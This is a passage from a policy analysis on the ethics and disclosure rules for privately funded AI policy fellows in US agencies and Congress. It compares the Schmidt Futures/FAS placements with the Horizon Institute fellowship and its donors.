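Even a complete form would not reveal a donor to the filer's employer, because the forms cover the filer's own income, assets, debts and positions. An FAS fellow's form would name FAS and not Schmidt Futures. Officials at the four agencies GAO examined for its 2022 report said they checked assignees for financial conflicts the same way they checked permanent staff. That check suits someone who has left their old job, but an assignee still holds theirs. In 2005 GAO criticised the Department of Homeland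 Security for giving assignees only the standard ethics training despite their unusual situation.

Central records are even weaker. The Energy Department told GAO it had taken 53 assignees between fiscal year 2016 and June 2019, but OPM's database showed one. Agencies must tell OPM about people on temporary appointments but not about detailees, and all four agencies used only detailees. When GAO recommended that OPM collect the missing numbers, OPM objected that the extra reporting would burden agencies and might discourage them from using the programme. GAO replied that OPM could simply ask agencies for their lists at regular intervals, as GAO had done. Most had supplied complete data promptly, although the Defense Department could not for some of its components.

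### Keep the programme, but report more

Cui and colleagues want to keep the IPA because agencies need technical experts whom they cannot hire quickly through normal routes, some of whom they need only temporarily. They accept that fixing federal hiring would be better, but doubt that Congress will do it soon. GAO's interviews support the practical case. Officials at the Pentagon's research agency, for instance, credited a project under a borrowed AI programme manager with major advances in voice recognition. GAO also found that agencies usually filled these posts through existing contacts rather than open advertisements, which is quick but favours people who are already well connected.

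One proposal would vary the safeguards by job. Department heads would personally approve assignees for senior posts with lasting authority, but not every data scientist. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) would publish a yearly count of assignees and the average share of costs that agencies pay. For senior assignees, it would also publish names, positions, home institutions and pay arrangements. OPM and the Office of Government Ethics would issue joint rules to correct agencies' misreadings of the law, such as the belief that assignees can never work with their home institutions.

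These reforms would have exposed the Livermore and HUD assignments to outside scrutiny, because the conflict in both cases lay with the home institution. They would have helped less in the Schmidt case, because an entry for an FAS fellow would have listed FAS but not its funders. OPM could fix this by also publishing the home institution's main donors.

Some critics think the IPA lets agencies escape limits Congress set on purpose. James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, complained that the Securities and Exchange Commission seemed to be using the IPA to avoid normal hiring and federal pay limits, as FEDweek's *Comer Presses SEC on Use of Special Hiring Authority* reports. HUD's extra $40,000 shows that agencies can use it this way. Donor money strengthens the objection because it lets an office grow beyond the size Congress chose to fund.

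The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau answered part of a question that Cui and colleagues had left open, whether outside funding of assignees might breach the Appropriations Clause. That clause forbids spending from the Treasury without an appropriation by Congress. The Court upheld the bureau's funding seven to two, according to the American Constitution Society's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America, Ltd*. Katten's *Supreme Court Finds CFPB Funding Constitutional* quotes the ruling's test, under which an appropriation need only "identify a source of public funds" and authorise spending for designated purposes.

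The Court's test concerns public money, and a nonprofit that pays its own employee takes nothing from the Treasury, so the ruling does not endorse private funding of federal posts. *Appropriate Appropriations Challenges after Community Financial* points out that the Court also declined to consider other constitutional limits on how Congress funds agencies.

A law review article, *Public Functions and Private Resources* (2026), argues that presidents may accept outside help with tasks they could in principle do alone, such as preparing proposals for legislation. Enforcing laws and paying out benefits depend on resources that Congress controls, so private money may expand that work only as far as statutes allow. Some of OSTP's advice to the president arguably falls in the first group, while a fellow's work helping to run a grant programme falls in the second.

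The IPA is a statute that allows outside employers to bear the cost, so donor-supported assignments that follow its terms are probably lawful on this view too. Congress could still decide that an office has too many of them and set a cap, but setting a sensible one would require the figures that OPM has declined to collect.

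## Does the case carry over to Horizon and other AI policy fellows?

Schmidt Futures and the Horizon Institute for Public Service raise the same basic worry, that a donor with strong views on AI is paying people who help the government decide what to do about it. But many Horizon fellows work in Congress, where neither the IPA nor the executive branch's main conflict-of-interest statute applies. Horizon's critics also object largely to its main donors' beliefs, while Schmidt's critics objected mostly to his financial holdings, which are the kind of interest that conflict-of-interest law mainly covers.

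### Who pays Horizon

The fellowship began inside Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is closely associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many in the movement think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

In January 2022, Open Philanthropy (2022) recommended $2,869,940 for a first class of 15 fellows, or about $191,000 per fellow including the programme's other costs. Ten fellows went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to Senate offices. Some grants went to the fellows themselves and others to their hosts, and the public grant record lists each fellow alongside the host. This funding was earmarked and much more clearly documented than anything in the Schmidt case.

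Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, had no charity of his own when the programme started. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he called the relationship with Open Philanthropy "really hands-off" and said he had run the project independently. Horizon then became a separate nonprofit, and its later funding looks pooled. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile drawn from tax filings, lists $30.1 million from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave the most, $11.8 million (39 percent), for general support.

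A further 58 percent came through the National Philanthropic Trust, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable. These organisations manage donor-advised funds, accounts from which people recommend gifts to charity, and the filings list the organisation rather than the donor. For example, the Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund as another Horizon supporter, but no grantmaker of that name appears in Grantable's list. Moskovitz and Tuna may also have given through donor-advised funds, so their true share could be higher than 39 percent.

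Horizon takes no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs, a website that lists grants. If so, agencies presumably do not reimburse it, and donors cover the full cost of any fellow it pays in a federal office. Horizon can probably afford to turn a donor away, since Granted AI's *Horizon Institute For Public Service* puts its assets at $20 million.

### How a fellow reaches an office

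Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces Horizon's call for its 2027 class. Applicants answer written questions, then go through interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Selected applicants train part-time from January to March, learning how the federal government works and how to write policy memos. In April and May they approach the offices they want to join, while Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. Most receive several offers, and nearly all find a placement.

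The host office decides whether to take a fellow and directs the fellow's work. But Horizon decides who enters the pool, and the fellows cost the office nothing. Officials may have picked Marc Aidinoff before they found a funder for him.

Horizon also says that its policy is to refuse money from donors who seem to want specific policy outcomes, and that it takes no policy positions and does not screen applicants for ideology. These rules are sensible, but they depend on Horizon to apply them, and they give little guidance on what a fellow should do when an assignment involves a donor's interests.

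The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, went further when it ran its own congressional fellowship in 2018 and 2019. It published each fellow's stipend and supervising office. Fellows agreed not to work on anything that would benefit POGO, and POGO limited its conversations with them to employment matters. Finalists had to disclose their affiliations, and some fellows had to sell assets or recuse themselves. POGO policy analyst Tim Stretton described these standards to a House committee in *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs* and said they had not been an undue burden.

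Horizon has raised its pay and added a senior level. Most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000 in 2023. The 2027 rate is $130,000, or $78,000 for junior fellows, who can work only at think tanks. The new senior level pays at least $190,000 and is meant for people who will lead projects and advise senior decision-makers.

A separate AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which Horizon advertised in July 2026, places experienced people in executive-branch offices to work on AI security. fundsforNGOs' *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)* (2026) describes the posts as full-time, one-year jobs. Ogar's *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (2026) lists pay of $170,000 to more than $200,000 for fellows and at least $250,000 for senior fellows. In 2023, Zwetsloot warned against paying so much that fellowships attract people who would not later work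 for a government salary. Horizon is now seeking people who can contribute at once, so it may need to pay more, but its senior fellows could earn far more than the civil servants they work beside.

Horizon has given grants to FAS, which employed the fellows in the Schmidt case. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile of Horizon's grantmaking, lists $544,000 to FAS, 44 percent of the total. The grants may have paid for FAS to employ some of Horizon's fellows and lend them to agencies. Horizon starts paying its regular fellows only when their placements begin, so it would struggle to meet the IPA's 90-day rule if it lent them itself. The grants could equally have paid for something else.

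Lisa Einstein's fellowship makes the first explanation more plausible. The Tech Transparency Project named her as an FAS fellow with a tie to Schmidt, but she was also in Open Philanthropy's first class of fellows, with a placement at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. If both lists describe the same post, Open Philanthropy helped pay for a fellow whom critics had connected to Schmidt. A list of FAS fellows therefore doesn't reliably show who funded each one.

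### The October 2023 investigation

Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young were helping Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, lead Congress's work on AI regulation. Each of the three had a fellow who worked on AI or a closely related issue, according to Lazzaro's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023), Fortune's summary of the investigation. Other fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

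Politico also pointed to Open Philanthropy's ties with leading AI companies. It had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Anthropic named Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among its investors when it announced its first big funding round in 2021. One fellow had gone directly from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who sat on a committee that had just unveiled plans to license AI. Max Katz, who went to Heinrich's office in Open Philanthropy's first class of fellows, had come from the chipmaker Nvidia.

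The critics mainly charged that the fellows belonged to a network that wanted Washington to focus on AI's long-term risks, which could distract Congress from rules that would restrict technology companies sooner. According to The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, the AI researcher Deborah Raji argued that Open Philanthropy was pushing for licensing that only a few large, well-funded companies could cope with. On this view, licensing could protect the companies it covers, even if it looks strict.

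Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation. Its founders had run the fellowship as consultants until they could set up their own legal entity, and Levine denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in screening, training or placing fellows. His account fits the period after Horizon became independent better than it fits 2022. The programme then belonged to Open Philanthropy, which introduced the first 15 fellows as members of "our Technology Policy Fellowship", although Zwetsloot may well have made the choices alone.

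Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows and their hosts set their own agenda. He also said that former employees of AI companies do not necessarily support those companies and that some are quite critical of them. On the effective altruism forum, a commenter under *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA* thought it was fair to ask whether the movement's funders create problems by seeking influence inside AI companies.

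### The rules in Congress

Lazzaro and the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* both say the IPA allows nonprofits to pay fellows on Capitol Hill. This appears to be a mistake, because the IPA and section 209 concern the executive branch. House and Senate ethics rules cover fellows in Congress.

Private sponsorship of fellows is routine in Congress. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists Horizon among many other programmes. According to *How to host a fellow*, a guide from TechCongress, another technology fellowship, a congressional office may not contribute to a fellow's pay, unlike an agency that borrows staff under the IPA. TechCongress also interprets the rules to mean that a fellow should not replace a full-time employee, so it will not send fellows to the same office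 two years in a row.

The most important rule, in Stretton's account, bars fellows from work related to their sponsor's interests. As written, this rule is broader than section 208, which covers only financial interests in particular matters. The House Ethics Manual also allows private sponsors only if the arrangement "does not give undue advantage to special interests".

Stretton found enforcement weak. A Senate fellow has to sign an ethics agreement after 90 days of full-time service, and the supervisor has to report every quarter who pays the fellow and how much. When he testified, the public could read these forms only by visiting a Senate records office. The House required no such disclosure and kept no records of its fellows. POGO examined 2,014 Senate forms going back to 1988 and found that about 16 percent of the supervisors' reports omitted the source of the fellow's pay. Of 442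 reports filed between April 2016 and July 2018, about 14 percent still omitted it.

Some completed forms did not show the real payer. One fellow listed the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society that runs a large fellowship programme, although the money came from IEEE-USA, an engineers' group that recommends policy. A form that listed Horizon would be accurate but would similarly omit Good Ventures.

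Stretton later applied this criticism to Horizon, telling the Washington Examiner that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" to potentially write new laws, which he called a conflict of interest. The description fits a fellow who has just left OpenAI better than it fits the programme as a whole, since Horizon says it takes no corporate money and many fellows come from universities or government. But Stretton's objection also applies to funders outside industry, because he thinks fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest. Open Philanthropy has a declared interest in AI risk.

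The congressional rule is hard to apply to such a case. Horizon takes no policy positions, so almost nothing is off limits to its fellows if only the sponsor's interests count. If the donors' interests also count, an AI fellow could hardly work on AI. Stretton accepts that offices may ask why they should host experts who cannot work on their own subjects. He answers that fellowships exist to educate the fellow, not to give Congress free labour. Horizon promises to do both. However, Stretton and Zwetsloot agree that the long-term remedy is for the government to have enough expert staff of its own.

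Company funding would be a more direct test of Stretton's objection. A news report quoted on the forum belfry.rip describes a "rapid response cohort" of AI fellows in Congress that AAAS ran with substantial support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. The report attributes the list of backers to AAAS, but a forum quotation is weak evidence. If the report is right, companies that Congress might regulate were helping to pay for its AI advice, which is closer to a typical conflict of interest than anything known about Horizon's funding. Horizon's own grants also include $150,000 to AAAS.

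### Has a fellow changed a policy?

The available accounts show fellows working on policies that their funder's circle cares about, but none identifies a law, rule or vote that came out differently because of a fellow. The Washington Examiner published the most specific account in late 2025. It cited two fellows' profiles on Horizon's website that mention limits on exporting advanced chips to China, a policy many effective altruists favour. One fellow had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other had researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers them.

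The newspaper also noted that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted a Horizon fellow before introducing the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. National security conservatives had their own reasons to want such a bill, so the timing is weak evidence that the fellow influenced it.

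Horizon replied that its fellows and donors "span the ideological spectrum". The newspaper counted nine fellows who had worked in Republican congressional offices and six who had worked in Democratic ones. A source close to Horizon said fellows held a wide range of views on export controls and effective altruism, and some have published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI. The effective altruism movement's opportunities board advertised the *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, but Horizon also recruits elsewhere, as Binghamton's careers page shows.

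Supporters have not measured the fellows' effect on policy either. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable review by an adviser to donors, relied on interviews with fellows and people who work in policy. It concluded that it was too early to judge confidently how the fellowship affects careers. As an example of useful work, Zwetsloot cited a fellow at the Department of Health and Human Services who helped run its programme of free COVID tests and masks. Horizon says that more than 90 percent of its alumni have moved into full-time policy and government roles. Critics and supporters can both use that figure, since it suggests that a donor's one-year grant can influence who works in government long after it ends.

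### The two cases compared

Neither Lazzaro nor the Washington Examiner mentions the Schmidt case, although the two disputes involve many of the same facts.

| | Schmidt Futures and FAS | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Donor's financial stake | Schmidt had invested in several AI and defence companies | Moskovitz invested in Anthropic; Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI |
| Earmarking | Disputed; one e-mail suggests money for a named person | Grants for named fellows in 2022; general support from Good Ventures in 2023 |
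| Donors | More than 20, with Schmidt Futures below 30 percent | 11 grantmakers in 2022–2024, with Good Ventures at 39 percent |
| Seniority | Varied; one fellow became acting chief of staff at OSTP | Junior and mid-level at first; senior posts from 2026 |
| Subject | Many fields, including energy, education and AI | Mostly AI and biotechnology |
| Disclosure | Assignment agreements not public | Horizon publicises fellows; the Senate requires forms, but the House did not when Stretton testified |
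| Host's control | Schmidt Futures said OSTP had full discretion over hiring | The host chooses the fellow and directs the work |

The argument about private profit is stronger in the Schmidt case because Schmidt had many investments that government decisions on AI could affect. Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic raises a similar question on a smaller scale. An ethics officer could handle it the same way, by keeping Horizon fellows away from contracts or investigations involving the company. The OpenAI commitment is weaker evidence of a financial motive because the money was philanthropic.

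On the other points, Horizon is often the harder case. Its largest known donor provides a larger share of its funding, and its fellows are concentrated in the fields that donor cares about most. A Schmidt-supported fellow who evaluated education programmes could avoid AI, but a Horizon AI fellow cannot. Recusal would therefore either cover only a few companies or rule out the whole job. For broad AI policy, the realistic safeguards are to tell colleagues who funds the fellow and to ensure the fellow is not the office's only source of expertise. The second matters especially in a senator's office, where one fellow may know more about AI than everyone else.

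### The dispute in 2026

Horizon's critics in 2023 feared that its fellows would help AI companies escape regulation. By September 2026 senior officials in the Trump administration were attacking effective altruism for the opposite reason, that its warnings encouraged regulation. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". These remarks were about beliefs and did not mention fellowships.

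They came at an awkward time for Horizon. Applications for its Rapid Response Fellowship had closed on July 22, and all its posts were to be in the executive branch. Horizon's call for the 2027 class lists the Pentagon's research agency among past hosts and the Department of War among the places where alumni now work. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) also remains active in the field. In October, its *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) introduced a group of AI policy fellows whose subjects include how the government should evaluate advanced models before using them.

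An agency that distrusts Horizon's donors can decline its fellows without any new law. That is a real check on donors, but it could also lead officials to pick fellows for their politics. An office that turned them all away would still need to find AI experts elsewhere.
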